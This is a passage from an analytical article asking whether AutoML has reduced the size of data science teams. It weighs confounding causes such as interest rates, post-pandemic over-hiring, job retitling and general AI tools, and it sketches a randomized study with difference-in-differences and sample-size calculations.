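| Average team in 2025 | Number of teams needed to employ 275,600 people | Change since 2022 |
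|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,600 | +63% |
| 7 | 39,400 | +133% |
| 5 | 55,100 | +226% |

If AutoML had halved the average team, the number of teams would have had to more than triple in three years, which seems unlikely. A smaller reduction is possible, since companies that never had a data scientist may have hired their first. Data scientists also work in many industries. According to BLS, the five that employ the most, led by computer systems design (11%) and insurance (10%), together account for only 42% of them.

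Companies seldom publish the size of their data teams, and the reasons they give for changing it may not be reliable. Blaming layoffs on AI may make a firm sound more efficient to investors than admitting it hired too many people. Firms that sell data tools have a reason to report either that their customers' data teams are doing well or that they get by with fewer people, depending on what the tool is for.

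Published cases, such as McKinsey's retailer and Anthropic's data team, are more informative about how work is divided than about team size. The changes they describe could occur in a smaller team or in one of the same size that does different work. A useful survey would ask the same companies every year how many data scientists, data engineers and analysts they employ and how many models they have in use. If the companies changed each year, a drop in average team size could mean either that teams had shrunk or that the new respondents had smaller teams.

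### Why the record cannot isolate AutoML

Even reliable figures on team size would not show what caused any change, because several things that affect hiring happened within a few years of each other.

| Possible cause | When it began | How its effects would differ from those of AutoML |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | March 2022 | Hiring falls for other long-term projects too, such as new software |
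| Over-hiring after the pandemic | 2021 and 2022 | The companies that had grown fastest cut the most |
| New job titles | Gradually | The same duties continue under another name |
| General AI tools | Late 2022 | Software developers and writers feel the effects as well |
| AutoML products | 2017 and 2018 | Companies that make many standard predictions from tables change first, some of them before 2022 |

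Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, partly blamed the slowdown in technology hiring on overstaffing during the boom after the pandemic, according to CIO Dive. That boom ended while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates from near zero to over 5%. Higher rates make data science projects such as churn models less attractive, because they cost money now and bring returns later. According to Eastmoney's summary, almost half of US metropolitan areas had more job adverts in late September 2026 than a year before, up from about a tenth at the start of the year. If adverts for data and analytics jobs fell mainly because of the wider economy, they should recover along with the rest.

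New job titles affect counts of adverts even more than they affect official counts. Indeed Hiring Lab found that nearly 45% of data and analytics adverts contained AI-related terms at the end of 2025, compared with about 15% in marketing and 9% in human resources. In technology, adverts that mentioned AI were 45% above their February 2020 level while total adverts were 34% below theirs, so the share mentioning AI had more than doubled. Some of these jobs are probably data science jobs with a new name. If the music company advertises for an "AI engineer" to rebuild its churn model, Indeed may count the advert under software development instead of data and analytics, although the work is the same.

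The effect of general AI tools on data science jobs is the hardest to separate from that of AutoML. A data scientist who finishes a model in half the time may have used AutoGluon, a coding assistant or an agent that called AutoGluon, and has often used all three. Job records don't show which tool saved the time.

Commercial AutoML was on sale for about four years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If tuning models had taken up most of data scientists' time, demand for them should have weakened in those years. Instead, the official count was rising fast at the end of that period, although the new classification makes the size of the rise uncertain. Demand could also have held up because many companies had not yet tried the tools, so the timing is only rough evidence that tuning was not their main work.

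### A study that could isolate it

To measure the effect of AutoML, researchers need groups of companies that differ in whether they use it and, on average, in nothing else. A random draw can produce such groups:

1. The researchers recruit companies that have data teams but no AutoML product. For a year they record the number of staff by role and experience, the hours spent on each project and the number of models in use.
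2. A random half of the companies gets a free licence and training for three years. Every company keeps whatever general AI tools it already has.
3. The researchers collect the same records until the end and compare how much the teams in each half have changed.

The comparison subtracts one change from the other:

$$\text{effect of the offer} = (T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the average team sizes before and after among companies with the free licence, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the averages among the others. Suppose the first group goes from 10.0 people to 9.2 and the second from 10.0 to 9.7. The effect of the offer is then -0.5 people, because the first group shrank by 0.8 and the second shrank by 0.3 without the offer. Comparing only the first group before and after would overstate the effect as -0.8.

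Some companies offered the free licence will ignore it, and some that weren't offered it will buy a product themselves. If 60% of the first group use AutoML and 10% of the second do, the offer raised use by 50 percentage points. Dividing the offer's effect on team size, -0.5 people, by 0.5 gives a loss of 1.0 person, or 10% of the team, at companies that adopted AutoML because of the offer. This assumes that the offer affects team size only through use of the product.

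The study would have to be large, because teams grow and shrink for many reasons. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

companies, where $\delta$ is the effect of the offer and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes in team size, both as a share of the original team. With an effect of 5% and a standard deviation of 30% (a guess), $n$ is about 565, so the study needs more than 1,100 companies. If it recruited only 100, it would probably find nothing even if AutoML cut every adopter's team by a tenth.

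The records of models in use would show whether companies had used the saved labour to make more predictions, and the counts by role would show whether jobs had moved to engineers and analysts. Also randomizing access to pipeline-writing agents would create four groups: neither tool, AutoML only, agents only, and both. Companies that already rely on agents could not take part in that version, and by late 2026 it may be hard to find companies that don't.

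A cheaper study could use the years before ChatGPT. Job adverts often name the software a company uses, so the first advert that mentions DataRobot or H2O shows roughly when the company adopted AutoML. Researchers could then use payroll records to compare early adopters with similar companies in the same industry that adopted later. Interest rates and the pandemic would affect both groups. But companies chose when to adopt. One that bought AutoML because it could not find enough data scientists would have had a small team anyway, and the study would wrongly attribute the team's size to the software. The results would also apply only to the AutoML of those years.
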